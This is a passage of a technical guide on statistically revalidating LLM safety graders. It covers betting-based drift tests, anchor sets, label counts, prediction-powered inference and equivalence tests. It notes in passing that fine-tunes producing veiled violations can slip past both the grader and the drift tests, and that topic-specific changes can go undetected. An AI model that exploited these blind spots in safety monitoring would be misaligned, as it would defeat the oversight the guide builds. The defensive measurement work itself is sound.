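Ramdas and colleagues describe a family of tests that let people look at the data as often as they like. The idea is to treat evidence as a gambler's winnings. Suppose a gambler starts with $1 and bets that a grader has become worse at catching violations. The validated grader flagged 90% of the violations in an anchor set. At each turn, software picks one of those violations at random, the current grader labels it, and the gambler's money changes as follows:

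new wealth = old wealth × [1 + bet × (0.90 − result)]

The result is 1 if the grader flags the violation and 0 if it misses it. With a bet of 1.11, the gambler doubles their money on a miss and loses 11% of it on a catch. If the grader hasn't changed, it misses 10% of the time, so the bet multiplies the gambler's money by an average of 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 0.89, or about 1. The gambler can change the size of the bet each turn but has to choose it before seeing the result, so no strategy makes a profit on average if the grader hasn't changed.

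If sensitivity has fallen to 0.80, misses are twice as common and the gambler's money tends to grow by about 4.5% per violation. It would reach $20 after roughly 70 violations.

If the grader hasn't changed, the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20. If more than 1 in 20 gamblers stopped on reaching $20, their winnings alone would bring the average above $1, which is impossible when every bet is fair. This result, called Ville's inequality, holds however long the game lasts. The team can therefore check the total after every turn and raise an alarm at $20, with an overall false-alarm risk of at most 5%. In the coin-tossing simulation, a test of this kind gave false alarms in 3.1% of runs.

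A test like this can eventually detect any change in the average, even one too small to matter. To avoid this, Richter, He and colleagues (2024) add a tolerance in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*. They shrink the gambler's money slightly at every turn, so that it grows only if the change is larger than the tolerance. With the tolerance set to zero, they tested versions of Llama 3 whose safety training they had removed by fine-tuning. The test detected nearly 80% of even the versions closest to the original, with a false-alarm rate below 5%. But the test relies on an automated toxicity scorer, and a change in that scorer could look like a change in the model.

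### Telling a changed grader from a changed system

Li uses two betting tests to work out whether the system or the strong grader has changed. The main test watches for a fall in the quality of the system's outputs. A cheap grader scores every output, the strong grader scores a random 30% of them, and the test combines the two sets of scores. The other test uses 200 anchors with human labels to detect changes in the strong grader, since only those can alter the gap between its scores and the labels. After every five outputs, the strong grader re-scores one randomly chosen anchor, and the test checks whether the gap has changed.

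A rule then turns the two tests into a verdict:

- If neither test raises an alarm, the verdict is that nothing has changed.
- If the anchor test raises an alarm before the main test, or within a set number of outputs after it, the verdict is that the grader has changed.
- If the main test raises an alarm and the anchor test doesn't do so within that period, the verdict is that the system has changed.

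The waiting period is necessary because a stricter grader lowers the scores in both tests. Without the waiting period, the main test could raise an alarm first, and the team would wrongly blame the system.

Li tried this on 1,498 chatbot responses scored on five criteria and 1,498 summaries scored on four. Each simulated run had 1,200 outputs, with a change after the first 300. In one experiment, Li replaced the strong grader, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with Gemini 3.5 Flash, which was slightly more lenient. The largest shift on any criterion was about 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. Detection depended heavily on how many anchors the test used and how often the grader re-scored an anchor.

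| Anchors | Outputs between re-scorings | Version changes detected on responses | Version changes detected on summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 | 4 of 60 | 4 of 60 |
| 150 | 8 | 37 of 60 | 23 of 60 |
| 200 | 5 | 60 of 60 | 50 of 60 |

Even with 200 anchors, the median delay was about 500 outputs on the chatbot responses. The rule never attributed the effect of the version change to the system, but this was an easy case because the main test detects only falls in quality, and a more lenient grader raises the scores.

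A stricter grader is a better test of the rule. Li kept the same model but told it to "reserve 4 for flawless work" and to choose the lower score when in doubt. On the chatbot responses, the rule correctly identified the grader as the cause in 91 of 120 runs with a waiting period of 50 outputs, and in 110 with a period of 300. On the summaries, where the new prompt lowered scores further, the rule was right in every run with the 300-output period.

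However, Li had also made the system worse in half of those 120 runs. The rule counts "grader" as the correct verdict there, because a changed grader makes the main alarm untrustworthy. A team that got this verdict would still have to revalidate the grader and measure the system again to find out whether the system had declined.

Li compared the anchor test with what the paper describes as the industry's usual practice, a rolling test at the 5% level that runs again after every new anchor score. On chatbot responses, the rolling test raised a false alarm in 75% of runs in which nothing had changed, compared with 3% for the betting test. A more careful conventional method, which set its threshold using separate unchanged runs, raised false alarms in 8% of runs but detected only 8% of the version changes.

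The full arrangement costs about 64% as much as having the strong grader score every output. A cheaper version costs 21% as much but misses most declines in the system. The full version detected only 41 of 60 declines on the chatbot responses, and almost none on criteria such as verbosity, where the cheap grader's scores carried little information.

The method has further limits for safety testing. The anchor test pools all topics, so it could miss a change that affects only how the grader treats one topic, such as cybersecurity. If people's standards change, the human labels on the anchors go out of date. Li's experiments used quality scores, so the detection rates may not apply to safety verdicts. Most importantly, the method assumes that the strong grader is right as long as the anchors look normal. If a fine-tune produced veiled violations that the grader missed, both tests could miss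 them too.

### When a fixed interval beats continuous checking

Tests that allow researchers to look at the results at any time can be less likely to detect a real effect. Holmes and Walker (2026), in *Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference*, compare tests on simulated data with about 500 observations. A conventional test run once, at the end, detected the effect 90% of the time, while a betting test, which allows looks at any time, detected it 44% of the time. They report that existing anytime-valid tests often need nearly twice as many observations to match a conventional one.

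Whether this matters depends on how much money or labor each observation takes. At Li's prices, having the strong grader re-score 240 anchors costs about 37 cents, so doubling the number adds only another 37 cents. But if people need 40 hours to label a fresh sample, as in the Singapore study of programming feedback, doubling it takes another working week. So it makes sense to monitor the anchor set continuously and to label fresh samples at fixed intervals, with one planned test each time.

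A fixed interval also suits teams that publish on fixed dates. If a safety report comes out every three months, a check that finishes shortly before each report protects it, and a mid-quarter alarm may not change any decision. Waiting three months would be much worse for a dashboard that people use every day.

Holmes and Walker propose a way to stop a planned test early. As the data come in, the team calculates how likely the full test would be to raise an alarm if the remaining observations came from an unchanged grader. If that probability passes a threshold chosen beforehand, the team can stop and report a change. In their example, this detected the effect 91% of the time with a maximum sample only 2% larger. When there was an effect, it typically saved about a quarter of the observations. A labelling team could use it to stop labelling a sample once the grader has clearly failed. Holmes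 and Walker also describe a similar procedure for stopping early when the evidence points to no change.

### Cheap warning signs

Between labelled checks, a team can monitor the grader's underlying model for changes at almost no cost. Chauvin and colleagues estimate that hourly log-probability requests would cost 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices. For models that don't return log probabilities, their newer method uses prompts for which the model's two most likely first words are almost tied. At temperature 0, even a tiny change in the model can break the tie, so an answer that used to alternate between two words settles on one. They used this method to monitor 53 hosted models for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. Together AI's changelog confirmed that one of these changes occurred because the company had started sending requests for a Mistral model to a different model with twice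 as many parameters.

These probes can show that a model has changed, but not whether its verdicts are worse. If the grader's probe detects a change, the team should first re-score the anchor set, then draw a fresh sample if the scores have moved. If the probe detects a change in the tested model, the team should skip the re-scoring and draw a fresh sample. The newer method works best at temperature 0, which GPT-6 Astra doesn't allow, and it found suitable prompts for only 78% of the 131 hosted models in a wider survey.

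The flagged rate is another sign that takes no extra work to collect. In the first example, flags fell from 278 to 218 after the fine-tune, a drop 2.7 times as large as the typical random difference between two runs. That would justify an early check, although a safer system could have caused the same drop. Laboratories use patient averages in a similar way. *Integrating moving average control procedures into the risk-based quality control plan* points out that an error can begin between two control measurements and go undetected.

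Warning signs should bring a labelled check forward, but their absence should not postpone one. A probe that shows no change gives no evidence about new kinds of violation, and the flagged rate can stay steady while sensitivity falls if the true violation rate has risen.

A fast warning also cannot make up for a weak check. Suppose a probe detects 90% of changes almost at once, and the team finishes a labelled check a week later, after one affected report. If that check has an 80% chance of detecting the change and the next one is three months away, the average number of affected reports falls from nine to 4.5. It would fall to 1.5 if the labelled check always detected the change.

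## How many human labels a revalidation needs

The number of labels depends on the claim that the grader supports. A dozen labelled violations can be enough to check a claim that would hold even if sensitivity fell a lot, but checking a claim that would fail after a small change can take thousands of labels. Because a yes-or-no verdict carries less information than a score, the 20 or 100 essays that exposed new grader versions and the three patient samples in a laboratory's lot comparison are poor guides to the number needed.

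### From the claim to the tolerance

After the fine-tune in the 10,000-output example, the grader raised 218 flags with a specificity of 0.99. Suppose the safety case needs the premise "fewer than 2.5%". If exactly 2.5% of outputs were violations, there would be 250 violations and about 98 false alarms. The other 120 or so flags would be caught violations, so sensitivity would be about 0.48. The premise fails if sensitivity is any lower. In general:

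tipping point = [flagged rate − (1 − limit) × (1 − specificity)] / limit

With a limit of 1.5%, the same flags give a tipping point of 0.80.

These figures don't account for chance. Suppose people review the 218 flags and confirm 120 violations. A system that averaged 140 confirmed violations per 10,000 outputs would produce 120 or fewer about 5% of the time. To allow for this, the tester can divide 140 by 250 instead of 120, which moves the tipping point to 0.56. The validated sensitivity was 0.90, so the tolerance falls from 0.42 to 0.34.

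With the 1.5% limit, the same allowance gives 140 / 150, or 0.93, which is higher than the validated sensitivity. If the grader's sensitivity is 0.90, no number of human labels could show that it reaches 0.93, so the tester would have to grade more outputs. With 40,000 outputs and the same rates, the tipping point would fall to about 0.86, leaving a tolerance of 0.04.

A tester may need only 12 randomly drawn violations to show that sensitivity is above 0.56. If the grader misses no more than two of them, the tester can be 95% confident that it is, and a grader with a sensitivity of 0.90 would pass this test 89% of the time. But the fine-tune lowered sensitivity to 0.60, and the tester would need about 940 violations to give a grader that close to the tipping point an 80% chance of passing. It may then be easier to improve the grader or weaken the claim.

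### Precision, a minimum standard or a change

A tester who wants to report sensitivity with a margin of error can use the usual formula for a proportion:

violations needed = 1.96² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) / margin²

Estimating a sensitivity of 0.90 to within 0.05 takes 139 human-labeled violations. The same formula works for specificity, but with acceptable outputs, and estimating a specificity of 0.98 to within 0.01 takes 753 of them. The tester has to guess both rates beforehand. If sensitivity is 0.60 instead of 0.90, estimating it to within 0.05 takes 369 violations.

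Sometimes the tester only has to show that the grader meets a minimum standard. If the grader's sensitivity were 0.90, it would catch 29 violations in a row less than 5% of the time, because 0.90^29 is 0.047. So catching 29 violations without a miss shows a sensitivity of at least 0.90 with 95% confidence. A test that allows one or two misses needs more violations.

| Violations | Misses allowed | Chance of passing if sensitivity is 0.95 | Chance of passing if sensitivity is 0.98 |
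|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 0 | 23% | 56% |
| 46 | 1 | 32% | 77% |
| 61 | 2 | 41% | 88% |

Most graders that are comfortably above the standard fail the smallest plan, so a tester who used it might replace a good grader. Extending the sample to 46 after a miss would no longer give 95% confidence.

To detect a change, the tester compares sensitivity with an earlier value. If the old value is known exactly, the number of violations needed for 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting the change) with a one-sided 5% test is approximately:

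violations needed = {[1.645 × √(*a*(1 − *a*)) + 0.84 × √(*b*(1 − *b*))] / (*a* − *b*)}²

Here *a* is the old sensitivity and *b* is the new one. Detecting a fall from 0.90 to 0.80 takes 69 violations, and detecting a fall to 0.85 takes 253. These figures treat the old sensitivity as exact, but it was also estimated from a sample. If the tester compares two samples of equal size, detecting the fall from 0.90 to 0.80 takes 157 violations in each.

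A test that finds no fall in sensitivity doesn't show that there was none. To rule out a sensitivity of 0.80 when the true value is still 0.90, the tester swaps *a* and *b* in the formula and needs 83 violations instead of 69. For a safety claim, this is usually the better plan, with the tipping point in place of 0.80, because too small a sample then makes the grader fail, whereas in a test for a fall it makes the grader pass.

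When only the grader has changed, both versions can grade the same violations. The cases that both catch or both miss tell the tester nothing about which is better. Suppose the new version misses 12% of violations that the old one caught and catches 2% that the old one missed, so sensitivity falls from 0.90 to 0.80. The paired formula is:

violations needed = [1.645 × √*d* + 0.84 × √(*d* − *c*²)]² / *c*²

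Here *d*, the share of violations on which the versions disagree, is 0.14, and *c*, the change in sensitivity, is 0.10. The tester needs 85 violations, compared with 314 for two separate samples. If the two versions made unrelated mistakes, they would disagree on 26% of violations and the tester would need 159. Pairing therefore helps most when the new version behaves much like the old one.

None of these plans should be based on raw agreement. In the original example, 448 random outputs would be enough to estimate the 98.8% agreement to within one percentage point, but only about nine of them would be violations.

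### Why specificity can need more labels

Lee and colleagues give a formula for the uncertainty in a corrected violation rate:

variance = [*f*(1 − *f*)/*N* + (1 − *r*)² × *sp*(1 − *sp*)/*A* + *r*² × *se*(1 − *se*)/*V*] / (*se* + *sp* − 1)²

Here *f* is the flagged rate among *N* graded outputs, *r* is the violation rate, *se* is sensitivity and *sp* is specificity. *A* and *V* are the numbers of acceptable and violating outputs that people have labelled.

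For the original grader, with 139 labelled violations and 753 labelled acceptable outputs, the corrected rate is 2% plus or minus 0.87 percentage points. Uncertainty about specificity accounts for 81% of the variance and uncertainty about sensitivity for less than 2%, so labelling more violations would barely reduce the margin of error.

Estimating a specificity of 0.99 within 0.001 would take human labels for about 38,000 acceptable outputs. Having people review all 278 flags and remove the false alarms is much less work. The tester then divides the 180 confirmed violations by the sensitivity, and the margin shrinks to 0.31 points.

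False alarms matter more when violations are rarer. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest estimates the share of views that go to content breaking its rules. If 0.1% of content breaks a rule, a grader that wrongly flags 0.1% of acceptable content produces about as many false alarms as there are violations. Pinterest's rule of thumb is to correct the measured rate once the false-alarm rate reaches about a tenth of it. In this section's example, the false-alarm rate of 1% is more than a third of the measured rate.

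Lee and colleagues also work out how to divide a labelling budget between violations and acceptable outputs. When both error rates are low, the narrowest interval comes from approximately this ratio:

acceptable outputs per violation = (1/*f* − 1) × √[(1 − *sp*) / (1 − *se*)]

For the original grader, that is about 11. They suggest first estimating the error rates from a pilot of, for example, ten outputs of each kind. But ten acceptable outputs would usually contain no false alarms whether specificity was 0.99 or 0.95, so a safety tester needs to start from a larger pilot or the old validation results.

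In one example, about 200 labels narrow the interval for the corrected rate to less than ten percentage points. An interval of that width may be enough to compare two chatbots' win rates, but it is too wide to support a premise of "fewer than 2.5%".

*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses the same uncertainties to set a pass mark for the flagged rate. The pass mark is the number of flags expected from a system exactly at the limit, minus 1.645 standard errors. Suppose the limit is 2.5% and the tester has measured a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.99 on 100 violations and 1,000 acceptable outputs. A system at the limit would produce about 323 flags, and the pass mark is 263. If the tester knew both error rates exactly, the pass mark would be 293. With a measured sensitivity of 0.60, the pass mark drops to 187, so the fine-tuned system would fail with its 218 flags.

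The fine-tuned system's true rate is 2%, so the premise is correct, but the tester has too little evidence to show it. Reviewing the flags would help more than labelling another hundred violations.

### Finding enough violations

At a violation rate of 2%, a tester would have to label about 6,950 random outputs to find 139 violations, which would take more than 230 hours at two minutes each. Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues had the same difficulty in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026), when they tested language-model graders that look for problems such as leaked answers. They wanted about 100 confirmed problems, which would have meant reading about 1,000 transcripts even if 10% of them had a problem.

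They sampled by the grader's verdict instead, aiming for 25 flagged and 25 unflagged transcripts from each benchmark. Flagged transcripts are more likely to contain a problem, so people find more problems for the same effort. The tester then has to weight each label by the number of outputs it represents.

Suppose people label all 218 flags in the example and a random 1,000 of the 9,782 unflagged outputs. They confirm 120 violations among the flags and find eight in the unflagged sample. Each of those eight represents 9.8 unflagged outputs, so the grader missed about 78 violations, and its sensitivity is 120 / 198, or 0.61. If the tester didn't weight the sample this way, they would calculate 120 / 128 and report a sensitivity of 0.94.

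The estimate depends mostly on those eight missed violations. The sample could easily have contained five or eleven by chance, which would give a sensitivity of 0.71 or 0.53. Even with 1,218 labels, the 95% interval runs from about 0.44 to 0.78. Mohl and colleagues had the same difficulty when they labelled 167 of 895 transcripts to check a grader that detects broken tools. They estimated its sensitivity at 0.74, with an interval from 0.42 to 1.00, and never reached their target of 100 confirmed problems.

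This kind of sample can also directly test the claim that fewer than 2.5% of outputs are violations, because the confirmed flags and the estimated misses add up to the number of violations. Labelling 1,000 unflagged outputs gives a total of about 198 violations, but allowing for chance, the true rate could be as high as 2.6%. If people labelled 2,000 and found 16 misses, the upper limit would be about 2.4% and the claim would hold. This would require 2,218 labels in all.

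A tester can do better by sampling more of the unflagged outputs that a second model predicts are risky. Pinterest selects its daily sample partly using risk scores from its other safety models. At a fixed number of labels, this raised the share of violations in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11, depending on the rule. Every item keeps some chance of selection, and weighting corrects for the extra sampling, so the estimate stays unbiased even if the scores become less accurate. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, badly outdated scores widened the interval by 63% but did not noticeably bias the result.

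It is possible to rely on the scores too heavily. A violation with a very low risk score will rarely enter the sample, but when it does, it has an enormous weight. The effective sample size measures the damage:

effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / sum of squared weights

If 99 labels have a weight of 1 and one has a weight of 100, the sample gives about as much precision as four equally weighted labels. In the simulation, sampling in proportion to the risk score cut the width of the interval by about 46%. Sampling in proportion to the fourth power of the score made the interval 2.9 times as wide as sampling in proportion to the score itself.

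*Counting the Uncounted* (2026), which uses a model to find pregnancies in police crash reports, shows how large the weights can become. People read 25 of the 1,467 reports that the model rated unlikely to qualify, so each label stands for almost 59 reports. For a safety grader, a single violation found in a group like that would add about 59 missed violations to the estimate. The second model also needs to make different errors from the grader, or it will give low scores to the violations that the grader misses.

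### Deliberately enriched sets

Testers can also collect violations without random sampling, for example from old incidents, user reports or attacks written for the purpose. This is the easiest way to get 139 of them. Such a set has a far higher proportion of violations than real use does, but that doesn't matter because sensitivity depends only on the violations. The set still needs the right mix of violations.

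The grader that catches 95% of blatant violations and 45% of veiled ones had a sensitivity of 0.60 on the fine-tuned system, where 70% of violations were veiled. Its measured sensitivity would be 0.70 on an enriched set with equal numbers of blatant and veiled violations, and close to 1 on violations it had previously flagged.

If the tester knows the real mix, weighting the two results by 0.3 and 0.7 gives 0.60 again. The tester has to estimate the mix from a random sample, but estimating the share of veiled violations takes fewer labels than estimating sensitivity for each kind. The weighting can't account for a kind of violation that nobody thought to include. Mohl and colleagues used artificial violations only while developing their graders and measured the final error rates on real transcripts. Testers of safety graders can likewise use an enriched set to find weaknesses and a random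 or weighted sample to estimate the error rates they publish.

A system can also be so safe that people find no violations. If violations made up 5% of outputs and reviewers caught 80% of them, each output would have a 4% chance of revealing one. Mohl and colleagues calculate that about 75 outputs without a discovery are then enough to rule out a rate of 5% or more. With a grader that catches half of the violations, it takes about 120. Ruling out a rate of 2.5% or more with a grader that catches 60% would take 199 outputs without a flag. A tester who wrongly assumed that the grader catches 90% would stop at 132.

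### Several outputs from the same prompt

The formulas so far assume that each label adds independent information. Five responses to one prompt often resemble each other, so a grader that misses one violation is likely to miss the others. The usual adjustment is:

multiplier = 1 + (outputs per prompt − 1) × correlation

With five outputs per prompt and a correlation of 0.3 between the grader's errors, the multiplier is 2.2, and the tester needs 306 violations instead of 139. The multiplier for sensitivity depends on the number of violations per prompt, which can be high even when violations are rare overall, because a few successful attacks may produce most of them.

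The MLCommons jailbreak grader's reference set has 859 responses from 15 prompts, or about 57 per prompt. If the grader's errors had a correlation of 0.1 within each prompt, those responses would provide as much information as about 130 independent ones. The actual correlation may be lower, because the responses came from different attacks and tested systems. A tester planning a new sample can avoid most of this loss by labelling one or two responses from each of many prompts.

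### Mistakes in the human labels

When violations are rare, even careful labellers can make a good grader appear to miss many of them. Suppose people label all 10,000 outputs in the original example, recognise 95% of the 200 violations, and wrongly mark 1% of the acceptable outputs as violations. They label 288 outputs as violations, of which only 190 are real. The grader flags 171 of the real violations and about one of the 98 mislabelled outputs, so its measured sensitivity is 172 / 288, or 0.60, although its true sensitivity is 0.90.

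A larger sample wouldn't fix this, because the same share of the labels would be wrong. The tester could have a second person, who hasn't seen the grader's verdicts, check every output that the first person marked as a violation. This would take 288 extra readings, and it would remove nearly all the false violation labels if the two people's mistakes were unrelated. Rechecking only the outputs on which the first person and the grader disagree takes fewer readings, but it biases the result in the grader's favour because nobody corrects the mistakes that the person and the grader share.

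A grader looks better than it is when labellers make the same mistakes. If labellers overlooked 10 of the 20 violations that the original grader missed, its measured sensitivity would rise from 0.90 to 0.95. Mohl and colleagues acknowledge that their reviewers may have overlooked problems in long transcripts. The reviewers could also see the graders' outputs for the final test set, which probably helped them find problems but may also have drawn them towards the graders' answers.

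Pinterest compares its grader with the majority vote of three people. Dobi and colleagues report that such a majority vote differs measurably from a single reviewer's label. Labelling everything three times would triple the cost, so a safety tester might collect extra labels only for possible violations and borderline cases.

### Minimum numbers for subgroups

A grader with an overall sensitivity of 0.90 can still miss half of the violations in one category. Estimating sensitivity to within 0.05 in each of eleven categories of harm would take 1,529 violations in total, and few testers could find that many.

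The zero-miss plan needs 29 violations per category, or 319 in total, and would be far too strict. A grader with a sensitivity of 0.95 in every category would have a 23% chance of passing each one and almost no chance of passing all eleven. A lower, more realistic standard is to test 12 violations per category and allow up to two misses. The same grader would then pass all eleven categories about 80% of the time, while a category with a sensitivity of 0.50 would usually fail. This takes 132 violations, nearly the same number as the overall estimate needs.

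A tester with some labels left over should use them where the grader is least reliable. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, gives an example with two groups of 500 outputs, where the grader predicts human ratings well in the first group and poorly in the second. The best plan takes 33 human labels from the first group and 61 from the second. Taking 150 from the first and 45 from the second uses about twice as many labels and is no more precise. However, the saving over sampling both groups at the same rate is at most 13% in Kim's examples.

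### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) corrects the flagged rate without estimating the grader's error rates. The tester has people label a random sample of the current outputs, and measures how far the grader's flagged rate on that sample is from the human one:

estimated violation rate = flagged rate on all outputs − (flagged rate on the sample − human violation rate on the sample)

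Suppose the grader flags 2.18% of the fine-tuned system's 10,000 outputs. In a random sample of 2,000 of them, it flags 44 and people find 40 violations, so the grader's rate is 0.2 percentage points too high. Subtracting this from 2.18% gives an estimate of 1.98%, very close to the true 2%. The fall in sensitivity doesn't bias the estimate because the sample comes from the fine-tuned system.

A refinement called PPI++ adjusts how much the estimate relies on the grader. It starts from the violation rate in the human labels and adds only a fraction of the difference between the flagged rates on the two sets of outputs. If the grader is poor, the fraction is close to zero and the estimate relies almost entirely on the human labels.

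Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compared these methods on people's votes between pairs of chatbots, using 10% of the votes as human labels. Over 1,000 random splits, the 90% intervals averaged 0.27 to 0.30 wide with PPI++ and 0.76 to 0.96 wide with the correction formula. The graders were weak, and the correction formula does especially badly with weak graders. The table applies the paper's formulas to the 10,000-output example and shows how many random human labels each method needs to match 100 labels used without a grader, if the tester can grade unlimited outputs.

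| Method | Original grader | After the fine-tune |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 100 | 100 |
| Correction formula, with newly measured error rates | 74 | 213 |
| PPI | 60 | 91 |
| PPI++ | 43 | 68 |

After the fine-tune, a tester would do worse using the correction formula than ignoring the grader and counting the violations in the human sample. Feng and colleagues derive a condition for when this happens. Lee and colleagues found the same problem on real data, where none of the seven graders they tested on chatbot comparisons was good enough for the formula to beat human labels alone, although a grader on an easier benchmark was.

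Even a very large number of graded outputs can't replace all the human labels. Kim shows that the saving depends on *R*², the squared correlation between the grader's verdicts and the human labels. The number of human labels can't fall below 1 − *R*² times the number needed without a grader. In the example, *R*² is 0.57 before the fine-tune and 0.32 after it, which gives the 43 and 68 in the table.

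For a fixed number of graded outputs *N*, Kim's formula can be rearranged to give the human labels needed:

human labels = *N* / [1 + (*N*/*H* − 1) / (1 − *R*²)]

*H* is the number of human labels needed without a grader. It is 3,012 for estimating a 2% violation rate within 0.5 points. With 10,000 graded outputs, the same estimate takes about 1,550 human labels with the original grader and 2,270 after the fine-tune. A tester who used the old *R*² to plan after the fine-tune would collect too few labels, and the margin would be 0.6 points instead of 0.5. This is a much smaller problem than the false improvement to 1.33% that the old error rates produced.

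The results from Kim and from Chen and colleagues require people to label outputs drawn at random, or with known probabilities, from the ones the tester wants to describe. An enriched set isn't drawn this way, so the tester needs to use the correction formula and make sure the set has the right mix of violations. For a fresh random sample, PPI++ is the better choice. The tester can still report sensitivity and specificity from the same labels, because a violation rate alone doesn't show what kind of mistakes the grader makes.

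### Reusing old labels

A tester who has hundreds of labels from the last validation can reasonably reuse them when only the grader has changed, but doing so is risky after the tested system changes.

Suppose the grader caught 90 of 100 violations in the old sample and catches 24 of 40 in a fresh sample from the fine-tuned system. Pooling the two samples gives a sensitivity of 114/140, or 0.81. This is just above the 0.80 needed to support "fewer than 1.5%" before any allowance for chance, but the grader's sensitivity on current outputs is 0.60.

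The tester could count each old label as a fifth of a new one. The estimate would then be 42 out of 60, or 0.70, which is closer but still too high. Bayesian methods make similar compromises more systematically, and *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) mentions versions of PPI that use earlier information about a grader's errors. Feng and colleagues show that setting plausible limits on the error rates can also make a test more powerful. But if the tester assumed from the old validation that sensitivity was at least 0.80, no amount of new data could bring the estimate down to the correct value of 0.60.

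Pooling the samples only if they don't differ significantly is unreliable when there are few new labels. With 100 old violations and 40 new ones, a significance test would detect a fall in sensitivity from 0.90 to 0.80 only about half the time. Otherwise, the tester would pool the samples and estimate sensitivity at about 0.87. Finding out whether old labels are safe to reuse can therefore take as many new labels as the tester hoped to save.

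Fiedler shows that when testers use one model's labels to correct another model's results, PPI++ is unbiased only if it reduces to the ordinary correction formula, and it then has that formula's weakness.

Reusing labels to choose a grader causes a different problem. Suppose a tester tries ten graders, each with a sensitivity of exactly 0.90, using the plan with 61 violations and two allowed misses. Each has about a 5% chance of passing. If their errors are unrelated, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%, and the tester would probably choose that one. Feng and colleagues recommend keeping a separate set of labels for choosing the grader. If that isn't possible, the tester can divide the 5% level by the number of graders, so each of the ten has to pass at the 0.5% level. With no misses allowed, that takes 51 violations instead of 29.

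## What to do with the result

A revalidation gives the test team new error rates, each with a margin of error. The team then has to decide whether to keep using the grader and whether the safety claims it has published still hold. In the 10,000-output example, the premise "fewer than 1.5%" holds after the fine-tune only if the grader's sensitivity is above about 0.80. The table shows three possible results. Each 90% interval leaves a 5% risk of error on either side.

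| Violations caught | Sensitivity (90% interval) | Outcome | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 178 of 200 | 0.89 (0.85 to 0.92) | Within tolerance | Keep the grader and the claim |
| 120 of 200 | 0.60 (0.54 to 0.66) | Outside tolerance | Stop using the old error rates and review earlier results |
| 34 of 40 | 0.85 (0.74 to 0.92) | Too uncertain to tell | Suspend the claim and collect more evidence |

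The last result doesn't count as a pass, because a sample of 40 violations is too small to distinguish a grader with the validated sensitivity of 0.90 from one with a sensitivity of 0.80. The estimate of 0.85 is above 0.80 and isn't significantly different from 0.90, since a grader with a sensitivity of 0.90 would miss six or more of the 40 violations about 21% of the time. But a grader with a sensitivity of 0.80 would miss six or fewer about 29% of the time.

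### Why "no significant difference" is not equivalence

A significance test assumes that nothing has changed and measures the evidence against that assumption. With few labels, it will rarely give a significant result, whether or not the grader has become worse. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found the words "no effect" in 108 articles in one psychology journal, and almost all of them based that conclusion on a non-significant result.

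An equivalence test starts from the opposite assumption, that the change is large enough to matter, and the data have to rule that out. The tester first sets a lower and an upper bound on the changes that wouldn't matter. One test then checks whether the data rule out a change below the lower bound, and another does the same for a change above the upper bound. If both succeed at the 5% level, the tester can treat the two values as equivalent. Checking whether the whole 90% interval lies between the bounds gives the same answer.

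Lakens gives the example of a study on whether seeing organic food makes people judge others more harshly. A replication found average judgements of 5.25 in the control group and 5.22 in the organic food group, on a seven-point scale. The researchers had set the bounds at 0.384 points in either direction, and both tests succeeded, so they could reject any effect larger than that.

A change can also be statistically significant but harmless. If the grader caught 1,760 of 2,000 violations, its sensitivity would almost certainly have fallen below 0.90 but would still be well above 0.80. The team could keep its claim and use 0.88 in the correction formula from then on.

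Small samples usually give an inconclusive result, which the University of Oxford, describing a 2026 paper on equivalence testing, calls "the honest answer". A team that wants a clearer answer should fix the size of a second sample before drawing it and divide the 5% risk of a false pass between the two tests. If the grader's true sensitivity is 0.85, a second test at the 2.5% level needs about 470 violations for an 80% chance of showing that sensitivity is above 0.80. Weakening the claim about the grader's sensitivity may take less work than collecting that sample.

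The bounds have to come from the safety claim. Lakens suggests that psychologists who have no practical limit in mind use the smallest effect they have the resources to detect as the bound. A safety tester who did this with 40 violations would accept a fall in sensitivity of about 0.13, but the safety claim fails after a fall of 0.10.

The tester also has to decide whether a grader that has improved should fail the test. *AltRA-Test* (2026), a method for checking whether a language model can replace a human annotator, has a one-sided version that a better-than-human model can pass and a two-sided version that it should fail. With the same margin, the better model passed the one-sided version 98% of the time and the two-sided version 3% of the time. A team that replaces its old error rates with newly measured ones needs only the one-sided version, but a team that wants to keep the old rates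 needs the two-sided version for specificity, because an unnoticed rise in specificity makes the corrected violation rate too low.

### Shifted scale, changed order and lost resolution

A grader outside the tolerance isn't always beyond repair. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Guijia Zhang and Harry Yang sort the failures of new grader versions by what it takes to fix them. They treat a score as the result of a short calculation:

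score = *g*(*w* · *z* + *b*)

Here *z* is the grader's assessments of an item on several criteria, such as soundness and novelty. The weights *w* determine how much each criterion counts, *b* is the grader's general leniency, and *g* converts the total into a score. A new version of the grader can change *b*, which shifts scores up or down, or *w*, which changes the order of the items. It can also flatten *g*, so that good and bad items get nearly the same score.

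Zhang and Yang tested this on 348 research proposals based on machine-learning conference submissions from 2022 to 2026, all with ratings from human reviewers. They kept the proposals and model weights fixed, so a provider couldn't change a model during the study, and registered their main tests in advance. The table covers the larger pool of proposals, which excludes the 48 they used as anchors. Shifts are in standard deviations of the scores.

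| Change of version | Average shift | Rank correlation between versions | Turnover in the top 30% | Pairs of proposals with tied scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.33 more lenient | 0.61 | 37% | 18% |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.11 stricter (could be zero) | 0.51 | 39% | 26% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.45 more lenient | 0.18 | 59% | 86% |

Some of the turnover is noise, because the same version picks a somewhat different top 30% when it scores the pool twice. In a separate comparison, changing versions added 12 to 35 percentage points of turnover beyond this noise.

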